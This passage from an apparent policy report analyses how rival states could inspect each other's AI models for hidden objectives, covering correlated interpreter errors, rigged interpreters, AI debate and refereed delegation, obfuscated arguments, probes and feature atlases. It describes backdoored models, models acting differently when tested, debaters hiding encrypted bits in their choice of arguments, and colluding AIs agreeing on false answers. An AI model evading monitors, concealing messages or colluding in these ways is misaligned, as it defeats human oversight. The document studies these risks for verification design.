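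Interpreters that have nothing in common will still fail together on models that are hard for any interpreter to read. Suppose 90 per cent of hidden-objective models are easy, with a 1 per cent miss rate, and 10 per cent are hard, with a 41 per cent miss rate. The overall miss rate is 5 per cent. Even if two interpreters' errors are independent on each model, their misses will have an r of 0.3 across all the models, because they cluster among the hard ones. A rival that wanted to cheat would submit a hard model, which both interpreters would miss about 17 per cent of the time.

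Szablewski and colleagues found some evidence that such models exist. Their distilled models were generally harder to read with all four methods they tried: the activation oracle, the two lenses and a technique that changes the activations. If a state had four interpreters based on these methods, one easy training trick might weaken them all.

When models make similar errors, researchers often can't tell whether the questions are hard or the models share a gap in training. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Similar training text or the questions themselves could have caused the correlation. The distinction matters to an inspecting state because a new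 interpreter with different training could fill a shared gap, but might not help with a target network that is hard to read by any means.

### Whether networks converge on the same representations

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a deeper reason to expect shared errors. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the hypothesis is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same things close together. For example, both might place "radar" near "missile warning" and far from "cake".

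If the hypothesis is right, an interpreter trained to read its own country's networks would have a better chance of reading a rival's. It would also be less independent of the rival's interpreter. If two networks place an attack plan very close to a defence plan, the interpreters built on them may both confuse the two.

Researchers disagree about how far the convergence goes. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) summarises the 2026 paper's retest of the hypothesis as finding that agreement about which items are nearest neighbours survived, but agreement about the overall arrangement largely disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the larger-scale pattern of relations also converges, though exact distances converge much less. Part of the similarity may come from the networks' common design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained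 networks with random weights scored 0.86 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained networks scored 0.61.

The same study found that models with up to 72 billion weights converged mainly in the stages that process the input, not in the later stages that produce a decision. If that holds for larger models, convergence would help an interpreter recognise that a rival's model is processing something about radar, but would be less help in predicting whether the model will attack it. The models were also most similar on hard problems that they got wrong, so two interpreters could represent a target in the same way and both be mistaken.

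### Measuring the correlation

The states can estimate r by running both interpreters on the same planted-objective models and counting how often both miss. Suppose that out of 200 such models each interpreter misses ten, and that six of these are the same. Then

r = (6/200 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.58

They should make a separate estimate for false alarms, using clean models, and, as with miss rates, another for each method of planting.

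Joint misses are rare, so the test has to be very large. Sixty planted models are enough to bound one interpreter's miss rate at 5 per cent. But if two interpreters each miss 5 per cent of models and their errors have an r of 0.5, there is a 20 per cent chance that they never miss the same model in a test of that size, and the states might wrongly conclude that the errors were independent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that both miss the same model no more than 0.25 per cent of the time would take about 1,200 planted models without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. A cautious state would therefore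 assume a substantial r unless it had a great deal of evidence for a low one.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help to show whether two interpreters fail on the same target because it is hard or because they share a gap. The method estimates each question's difficulty from how often other models fail on it. It then checks whether two models fail together more often than they would at that level of difficulty if their errors were otherwise independent. It gives more weight to joint failures on easy questions, because two good models that both fail where nearly all others succeed probably have something in common. Two states would need several other interpreters to estimate difficulty this way.

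### Building interpreters that fail differently

Small variations between interpreters are not enough to make their failures independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the instructions to a model barely changed which tests its programs failed. Voting among programs from the same model achieved about a quarter of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and mixing models raised this to 44 per cent. The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is a bad sign for inspectors looking for an attack that only a rare message would trigger.

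Interpreters that use different kinds of evidence should differ more. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified a tendency to give in to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had summaries from another auditing agent, compared with 17 when it had only chat. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. Giving one agent both sources did not combine their strengths, because agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often. Inspectors would do better to run separate investigations and compare the reports at the end. For instance, one interpreter might read activations, another might use only conversation, and a third might train a copy of the target to see what it learns unusually fast.

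The two interpreters with the best individual scores may not make the best pair. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes this point about language models in general. Two interpreters with miss rates of 5 per cent and an r of 0.5 miss together in 2.6 per cent of cases. If the state replaced one of them with an interpreter that missed 10 per cent but had an r of only 0.1 with the other, that figure would fall to about 1.2 per cent.

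Giving some verdicts more weight than others is a weaker remedy. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that resembled each other or the model they were judging, and this raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Kohli tried established methods of weighting votes and recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

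Knight and Leveson pointed to the practice of hardware engineers, who search for ways all their backup parts could fail at once and then change the design. Inspectors could collect the planted models that every interpreter missed, find what they have in common, and build a new interpreter to catch them. This is better than hoping that separate teams will happen to differ, but it addresses only the shared failures found with the test models.

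### What a split verdict means

When one interpreter returns "clean" and the other "prohibited objective", the analysts learn surprisingly little about the target. If misses and false alarms both occur at rate p with correlation r, the interpreters disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

whether or not the model has a hidden objective. The probability therefore goes back to the 20 per cent the analysts started with.

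When two interpreters disagree, one of them must be wrong, and inspectors know where to focus. They can ask the interpreter that raised the alarm for an input that makes the model attack, then run the model on it. If the interpreter can't supply one, the states might have the two interpreters argue the case before a judge.

A majority vote can discard a correct finding that only a few interpreters make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Identifying the correct model on a legal question requires already knowing the answer, but an inspector can check a reported attack by reproducing it. One interpreter that finds a reproducible attack should therefore outweigh any number that do not.

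The rate of disagreement also gives a rough check on whether the interpreters' errors are independent, even on real models, whose aims nobody knows. Two independent interpreters with 5 per cent error rates should disagree on 9.5 per cent of models, and two whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 should disagree on about 4.8 per cent. If they almost never disagree, they may both be more accurate than the tests suggested, or they may be making the same mistakes.

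### When the rival has rigged its interpreter to agree

The rival may offer its own interpreter as the second opinion. If the rival built that interpreter to clear its own models, a verdict of "clean" provides no evidence, and the probability of a hidden objective stays at 1.3 per cent, where it stood after the inspecting state's interpreter gave its verdict.

Testing may not expose this if the interpreter misreports only when it detects a prearranged pattern in the rival's real model. Its errors in the test might then look independent, and a state that used the measured r would give its verdict far too much weight.

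Suppose the analysts believe there is a probability s that a rival which has hidden an objective has also rigged its interpreter, and that the errors are otherwise independent. Both interpreters then miss with probability

p[s + (1 − s)p] = p² + s p(1 − p)

This is the original formula with s in place of r. A 50 per cent suspicion of rigging has the same effect as a correlation of 0.5, and the probability after two clean verdicts is again about 0.7 per cent. Better engineering cannot reduce s, which depends on how much the inspecting state knows about how the rival built its interpreter.

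A verdict of "prohibited objective" on the rival's own model would be far more persuasive than a clean verdict if it came from the rival's interpreter, since the rival had no reason to rig the interpreter that way. For a second opinion on a clean verdict, the inspecting state would do better to have another of its own teams build an interpreter from a different base model. It should also keep that interpreter secret, because if the rival trained its model against both interpreters, any correlation measured beforehand between their verdicts would not apply to that model.

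## Letting rival interpreters debate before a judge

When the two states' AI interpreters disagree about a model, the states can have them debate before a judge that is weaker than either of them. The inspecting state's interpreter would argue that the target model has a prohibited objective, and the inspected state's interpreter would argue that it has none. Each challenges the weakest step in the other's case. The other supports that step with smaller ones, and the challenger attacks the weakest of those, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check.

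The accuser might claim, for example, that the model will attack radar stations once war seems certain. When the defender challenges this, the accuser cites a group of activations as representing the decision to attack. The defender replies that the same activations respond to any mention of radar, including radar repair. The judge can test that by giving the model a text about radar repair and reading those activations.

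Each side in a debate has a strong reason to find the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't need to know where to look. Two dishonest interpreters would outvote one honest one, but a single honest interpreter may be enough in a debate, as long as it can find the false step and the judge can check it.

### Settling a dispute about a computation

The method is exact when the two sides disagree about a program's output. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum considered a customer who rents computing power from several companies and trusts none of them. They proved that the customer can always identify the right answer if at least one company is honest. The method takes its name from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

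Suppose two states run an agreed interpreter on an agreed target, and one reports "clean" while the other reports "prohibited objective". The run takes 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many for the judge to repeat. The two sides agree about the contents of the computer's memory at the start and disagree about them at the end. The judge then does the following:

1. Ask each side for a hash of the memory after step 2^39, the midpoint.
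2. If the hashes match, keep the second half of the run. If they differ, keep the first half.
3. Repeat with the midpoint of the half that remains.

Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so one step remains after 40 rounds. The two sides agree about the contents of memory before that step but disagree about the contents after it. The judge recomputes the step, which may be a single multiplication, and rejects any side that got it wrong.

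An honest side always wins because every hash it sends is correct, so its account of the last step is correct too. This assumes that nobody can find two different memory contents with the same hash. Each side sends only 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes if a hash is 32 bytes. If both sides lie, the judge may catch one and accept the other's false answer.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. Hashing a network's memory contents, which fill many gigabytes, takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, so hashing after every step would be too slow. Each side saves and hashes the network's state at intervals, then sends the judge all the hashes at once. The judge finds the first interval where the hashes differ, and the two sides re-run only that interval with more frequent hashes. With 20 intervals per round, each side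 repeats less than 6 per cent of the work. The judge narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Both sides' chips must give identical results, or rounding differences would look like cheating. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the additions, which roughly doubled the time needed to run the 8-billion-weight model. The software works only when each party uses a single chip, and the largest models need many. A mathematical proof that the computation was correct would need no second party, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. *TAO* (2025) tolerates small differences between chips. It also narrows the dispute to one operation, but then settles it by applying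 a limit on rounding error or, in some cases, by a committee vote, so its final check is not always exact.

Two rival states could use refereed delegation to settle what an agreed interpreter reported, or whether a training record is accurate. Each state can run the computation on its own machines, so China would not need to trust Intel or Nvidia, as it would if it relied on signed statements from protected chips. Neither method would show that the interpreter's report was true.

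### What is missing when the dispute is about an aim

The judge can find a disputed step by repeatedly halving a computation because both sides agree on the program and its input. No agreed program takes a network's weights and returns its aims, so a dispute about an aim has no list of steps to search. The states could define the aim as a certain interpreter's output, but they would then be accepting that output without checking it.

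*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) comes closer to this problem by studying how to judge opaque models. A judge has to pick the more accurate of two models with help from two competing AI helpers, one of which is honest. In the simplest version, the judge chooses some test questions and asks both helpers for the correct answers and for each model's answers. If the helpers disagree, the judge needs to check only one disputed answer, because the honest helper never misreports. The judge then believes the helper that was right about that answer.

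Two states could use this method to choose between two interpreters that they had tested on planted-objective models. It would save effort if confirming each model's true label took a lot of work. But the judge must be able to look up a correct answer, and nobody has one for the aims of a rival's real model. In its most demanding version, the method also requires helpers whose computing time can grow exponentially, even when they can read the models' weights.

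If the agreement prohibits conduct, the accuser can end the debate by producing a message that makes the model attack, but the defender has no equally decisive move.

### Debating a question the judge cannot compute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems give their answers, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge in a zero-sum game. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they said only experiments could confirm.

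"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not everything that could be said about the two places. If both debaters are good enough, each has chosen its best points, so the judge should reach the same conclusion as if they had heard everything.

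A theorem supports this in an idealised case. Let H be a fast program that acts as the judge and q the question. The answer is "yes" if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the first debater has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the second replies, the first has a further reply, and so on until the judge is convinced. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

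A debate over whether a model is clean needs only one move, in which the accuser names a message and the judge runs the model on it. An accuser with unlimited computing power would find an attack if there were one, so if it found none, that would prove the model clean. Real interpreters do not have that power. With the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, such a message exists but no feasible search will find it.

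The judge's own work can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, had one debater write down the output of every gate, or elementary operation, in a computation. The other debater then names a gate whose output is wrong. For a computation with s gates, the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3 bits

With 2^40 gates, the judge reads 43 bits: 40 to name the gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. The judge's time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. A bigger obstacle may be the debaters' ability to find the flaw, because in general the results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

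### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human judges and debaters, using physics questions among others. They found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot adapt its answer to what has been said since.

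They could not fix what they called the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. In their example, a quick test shows that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which.

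A defender could do the same in an inspection by dividing all possible messages into a million groups and claiming that the model is safe in each. The accuser might have strong internal evidence that some message triggers an attack, but no idea which group contains it. If the judge picked a group at random, the model would be safe in that group 999,999 times out of a million. The judge would see nearly the same thing if the model were clean and the accuser were lying.

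Barnes and Christiano also describe how people build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim with another of the same kind. After many rounds, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion. Debaters can do this without knowing secret mathematics, which makes the problem more serious for ordinary disputes.

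### What the later theorems assume

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the need for an all-powerful honest debater. In their protocol, the honest side can win using computation that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. But the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. An interpreter that recognises a hostile aim from a learned pattern may have no such argument to write.

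A constant number can also be large. One version of the protocol allows for human judgements that vary at random. It assumes that a small change in how people answer changes the chance of the final result by at most K times as much. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate this version with the number of samples the judge needs to settle a disputed step:

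192 d² log 100, where d is 150K rounded up

If K is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the formula gives about 20 million human judgements. The formula comes from a proof and nobody would run an inspection this way, but the number shows that the theorem does not yet describe a practical procedure.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) dealt with obfuscation directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities to dispute and bets on whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and a person judges the last one.

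Suppose the prover falsely claims that the network is clean and splits that claim across 1,000 groups of messages, one of which contains an attack that neither side can find. The estimator gives each group a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the attack. Whichever group the prover challenges is almost certainly safe, so the estimator's probability is wrong by only 0.001, and the prover wins almost nothing. The estimator can therefore keep the false argument from winning without knowing which group contains the attack.

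The theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected, has two parts. A dishonest prover gains almost nothing on average against a suitable estimator. An honest prover is sure of a positive reward if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and if its argument is stable. Stability means that when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed ρ. With d levels of splitting, the honest prover's expected reward is at least

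1/ρ^(d+1)

An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can be stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies will not change the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case. A claim that no message triggers an attack is much more fragile, because one exception makes it false. If the prover keeps dividing the messages in half, ρ is 2, since the whole set is unsafe if either half is. Forty divisions produce 2^40 groups and reduce the guaranteed reward to 1/2^41. The estimator must keep a liar's gain below that amount, and the theorem's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of the amount's inverse, which is 2^82.

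When the honest side has no sufficiently stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim. This would protect the inspecting state from a false clearance, but the inspected state might be unable to clear an honest model. The theorem also builds the estimator from the prover's own abilities, so to get the same guarantee, the accusing state would need to run the rival's interpreter, or an equally capable one, as part of its own interpreter.

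### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues tested a simple debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. In the debate, two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time. When it saw only four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

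The liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent. Two states should therefore make each interpreter commit to a specific claim before the debate begins. Neither program could lie about the pixels it revealed, a safeguard that an inspection may lack.

In 2023 and 2024, several groups compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An inspection that relied only on the rival's interpreter would be a consultancy in which the rival chose which answer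 to defend.

Later results are more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weak judge did better when it saw a critic's argument along with a stronger model's answer than when it saw the answer alone. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but success rates in all four games fell as the AI became stronger.

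*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges improved, but weaker AI judges mostly did not. In one comparison, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but the result gives no reason to expect debate to help every judge.

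A judge may also respond to how a debater presents its case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used instructions that changed the style of each statement but kept its evidence and conclusion fixed, so that the effect of presentation alone on the verdict could be measured. The study concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate.

Even in the better result for GPT-5.2, the judge was wrong almost 10 per cent of the time. That is nearly twice the 5 per cent miss rate in the earlier example, so a state with such an interpreter might do better without the debate. The questions in these experiments also had known answers, and none of the debates was about the aims of a neural network.

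### Who judges when each side believes only its own

A judge from either state would have a stake in the result. Both states might accept a neutral person or committee, but that judge would need to understand arguments about a network's internals. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges and testing which people judge well. They also warn that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. An official who expects the rival to cheat would find the accuser more persuasive, whatever the evidence.

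An AI judge would be faster, but the states would again have to agree on whose to use. It could also be biased even if nobody had tampered with it. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, so a judge built from one state's base model might favour that state's interpreter.

The states need a neutral judge only for disputes that call for judgement. If one multiplication or one run of the model can settle a dispute, each state can repeat it on its own machines without having to trust the other. The states could agree in advance to count only results they can both reproduce as findings. Everything else in the debate would be advice that each government could review with its own experts and AI.

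### Weak debaters, false accusations and secrets

One honest debater is enough only if it can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues note that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They avoid this by using the same network for both sides, and suggest letting each debater see the other's activations. Rival states would probably refuse to share so much. The state with the better interpreter could mislead the judge, either by defending its own hostile model or by making a rival's honest model look hostile. The states could have two copies of a jointly built interpreter argue opposite sides, but the copies would share blind spots and any tampering.

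A state that wants to leave the agreement may accuse its rival without believing the accusation. In a debate, it can challenge one step after another and claim that each failed challenge nearly succeeded. Barnes and Christiano faced a similar problem with debaters who kept returning to the same question, and deducted part of a debater's score for pursuing a point. Two states could limit the number of challenges and lower the limit after each one that failed. The limit should not apply to an accusation backed by a reproducible attack, which the judge can check easily.

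The judge also needs to be able to end a debate without a winner. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can show that the ignorance is justified. In an inspection, an interpreter could report finding suspicious activations but no message that triggered an attack. If the rules forced it to choose between "clean" and "prohibited objective", it would have to claim more than its evidence supported.

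Secrecy is another difficulty. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. An inspected state might refuse to show its training data, for example, because they describe its defences. The states could agree that a side loses any point it refuses to support, but an honest state would then sometimes have to choose between revealing a secret and losing the point.

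Refereed delegation reduces how much each side must disclose, because each can commit to everything by hash and reveal only the disputed piece. In Arun and colleagues' method, the inputs to the final operation take up a few dozen megabytes, and the judge's machine could examine them inside the sealed facility. Those inputs are still far larger than one line of text, and they could include some of the model's weights.

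A debate can leak secrets even if both sides tell the truth. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can often choose among several true statements that would all win, and use its choice to convey other information. In their model, the total information leaked can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If an interpreter could choose among 16 equally good arguments in each of 40 rounds, it could send 4 bits per round, or 160 bits in all, which is enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Their remedy checks for a consistent slant across several rounds, but it limits only the kind of leak they studied. Keeping the transcript inside the facility would prevent outsiders from reading the message, but the governments would then have less evidence for the verdict.

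Debate also depends on a real conflict between the two AIs' interests. If they shared an interest against both states, they could agree on a false answer, and the judge would have no disagreement to examine.

### Which disputes end in a test both sides can rerun

The table shows how debates about different claims would end.

| Claim in dispute | Final step | Can both states rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
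| The agreed interpreter returned "clean" | Recompute one operation | Yes, if their chips give identical results |
| This training record produced these weights | Recompute one operation | Yes, on the same condition |
| This message makes the model attack | Run the model | Yes |
| Changing these activations makes the model attack | Make the change and run the model | Yes, but a real message might never have that effect |
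| These activations represent a decision to attack | Test predictions that follow from the claim | Only the predictions |
| The model aims to destroy radar, not to obey a general | Weigh the evidence about its motives | Only if the two aims lead to different conduct |
| No message makes the model attack | None | No |

Debaters can sometimes turn a claim about a model's aim into a prediction that the states can test. In the case of the general, the accuser could predict that the model will attack the radar station even if the general orders it not to, and the defender could predict that it will obey. Both would commit to their predictions before the judge ran the model. The result would count against one explanation, though a model that recognised the test might behave differently in a real crisis.

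If an accuser fails to find a message that triggers an attack, that is still evidence that no such message exists, because the accuser had a strong incentive to find one. In the earlier example, the probability of a hidden objective after one clean verdict was 1.3 per cent. Suppose that an accuser would find a reproducible attack in 60 per cent of the models with hidden objectives that the first interpreter had cleared. If it searched and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 0.5 per cent. The 60 per cent would have to come from tests on models that the first interpreter had wrongly cleared, because an accuser that does well on easy models may fail on the hard ones that the first interpreter missed.

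## Using narrow interpreters so that each side has less to trust

Debate needs two very capable interpreters, and the more capable an interpreter is, the harder it is to check. The states could instead use narrow interpreters, which each answer one kind of question and have restricted inputs, outputs and abilities. A narrow interpreter can still go wrong, but in fewer ways, so each state has to take less on trust.

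In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed treating advanced AI as a set of services that perform bounded tasks, not as a single agent with its own goals. He argued that people can control a system, even one they cannot read, by restricting the information and resources it receives. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* discusses a similar idea, "limited AI", which includes systems with few abilities, systems whose goals extend only a few hours ahead, and systems trained without certain kinds of information.

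### Five ways to limit an interpreter

| What the states limit | Example | Worry it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Only "Does this model treat radar stations as targets?" | The inspecting state will search for military weaknesses |
| The training data | No text about either state's forces or AI companies | The interpreter will recognise whose model it is reading and favour one side |
| The abilities | A formula that multiplies and adds | The interpreter will plan, deceive or cooperate with another AI |
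| The memory | Erase everything after each model | The interpreter will carry secrets from one inspection to the next |
| The output | "Clean" or "prohibited objective" | The report will leak secrets |

An interpreter can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. An activation oracle limited to yes-or-no answers has a narrow output but keeps most of the abilities of the language model it came from. This combination is common because developers now usually make specialised tools by further training a broad model. Drexler argued that a system can have broad knowledge and still keep to a narrow task, but two rival states would have to check what else the system could do.

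Limits on output and memory work best together. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered an AI that would escape its confinement if it could, but can act only by answering questions. Their "low-bandwidth" design makes it choose from a short list of safe answers, in the extreme case yes or no. They warn that answers which are safe separately may be dangerous together, so the AI should be designed to maximize only its reward for the next answer. Inspections carry a similar risk, because a state that could ask 128 yes-or-no questions of its choice could extract a 128-bit encryption key, even if the interpreter kept no memory of earlier questions. The states would therefore have to fix the number of questions as well as their wording.

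Limiting the size of an interpreter's output does not prevent a false clearance, because a false report of "clean" takes only one bit, just as a true one does. To prevent one, the inspecting state needs an interpreter that is too simple to deceive it or one whose answers it can check.

### Linear probes

The simplest interpreter is a linear probe, a formula that turns a model's activations at one layer into a score between 0 and 1:

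s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length and b a fixed offset. If h contains 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 numbers of its own. To train it, researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled y = 1 (say, the model is planning an attack) or y = 0 (it is not), and choose w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

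This sum grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The probe outputs "yes" if s is above an agreed threshold.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They also pointed out that training a probe is a convex problem, so the training can't get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one. With a small penalty on large weights, there is exactly one solution. Two states that train a probe this way on the same labelled activations will therefore get the same probe, apart from rounding, and each can check the other's work. To check a large interpreter this way, they would have to replay its whole training run.

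Probes are also cheap to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones, somewhat more complex than the formula above, were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, and the paper's improvements to the probes did little against attackers who adapted to them.

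Anyone can inspect a probe's weights, but it may still be unclear what the probe measures. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) devised a game in which a model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell it to an ally but tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either the secret number or the answer the game calls for, because the two differ only with rivals. In a model that always lied to rivals, this probe ranked almost every pair of rival conversations the wrong way round, scoring 0.006 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, although it had about twice as many training examples.

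An inspecting state that had only seen the rival's model behave well would be in a similar position. It would need labelled examples of the deception it was looking for to be sure that its probe detected what the model represented as true rather than the output the model was supposed to give.

A probe with a high score can also have a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements on records of AI agents at work. The probe scored 0.979 at ranking deceptive records above others. But when the threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 18.9 per cent of the deceptive records, and at 2 per cent it caught 56.8 per cent. Suppose a probe had the same error rates on whole models as this one had at the 1 per cent threshold, and the analysts started from a 20 per cent probability of a hidden objective. An alarm would raise that probability to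 83 per cent, but no alarm would lower it only to 17 per cent.

### Published dictionaries and the reference feature atlas

A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a stock of labelled patterns, covers many more concepts than a probe. Researchers have published dictionaries of these patterns for several open models, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama. Both states could examine a published dictionary before an inspection, so neither could change a label afterwards without the other noticing. But each dictionary fits one model, so a rival's secret model would need a new dictionary.

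Rewording a text can also change the readings, even if its meaning stays the same. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and compared the twenty strongest features before and after. In one example, a small change of wording to a request about cultivating a pathogen changed the active features from disease to workplace culture. When one word was changed in GPT-2's input, the average overlap between the two sets of features was 0.37, where 1 means the same twenty features. For a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the overlap was 0.78, which fell to 0.54 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. Some of this instability may come from the models themselves, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of the one-word substitutions.

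Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, found a way to reuse a dictionary on new models. Their atlas, from July 2026, works as follows:

1. Train one dictionary of 65,536 features on a panel of four known models, and label the features once.
2. Run the panel and the new target on the same ordinary text. The panel's activations give a list of feature strengths, z.
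3. Find the table D that best predicts the target's activations h from z.
4. Compute the remainder, r = h − Dz, which is the part of the target's activity that the panel's features do not explain.
5. Train a small sparse autoencoder on r to see what that part contains.

Step 3 is an ordinary linear fit that both states could repeat. It used about 53,000 tokens of text, compared with 400 million for training a new dictionary.

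Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral models and in Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model promoted an invented dessert brand, defended Ptolemy's astronomy or slipped in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the feature that best separated the affected answers from ordinary ones matched the planted objective. On the Mistral models, the objective ranked twelfth on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a dictionary trained on the target and one other model. Suppressing the top six features cut the planted behaviour from 100 per cent of answers to none.

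However, Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing answers that showed the objective with answers that did not. They used the atlas to find the cause of behaviour they could already produce on demand, whereas an inspecting state may never have seen the rival's model misbehave.

The two sides would also disagree about which models to include in the panel. When Qwen was left out, the atlas's reconstruction disturbed Qwen's predictions about seven times as much as when it was included. The remainder, which the atlas failed to reconstruct, included features about emergency powers and suspending the media during unrest. If the inspecting state filled the panel with its own country's models, much of an honest rival's model might look suspicious just because it was foreign. Adding the rival's earlier models would reduce these false alarms, but the atlas treats anything the panel's models share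 as normal, so the rival could hide an objective by planting it in those earlier models too.

### A reader that tests one denial

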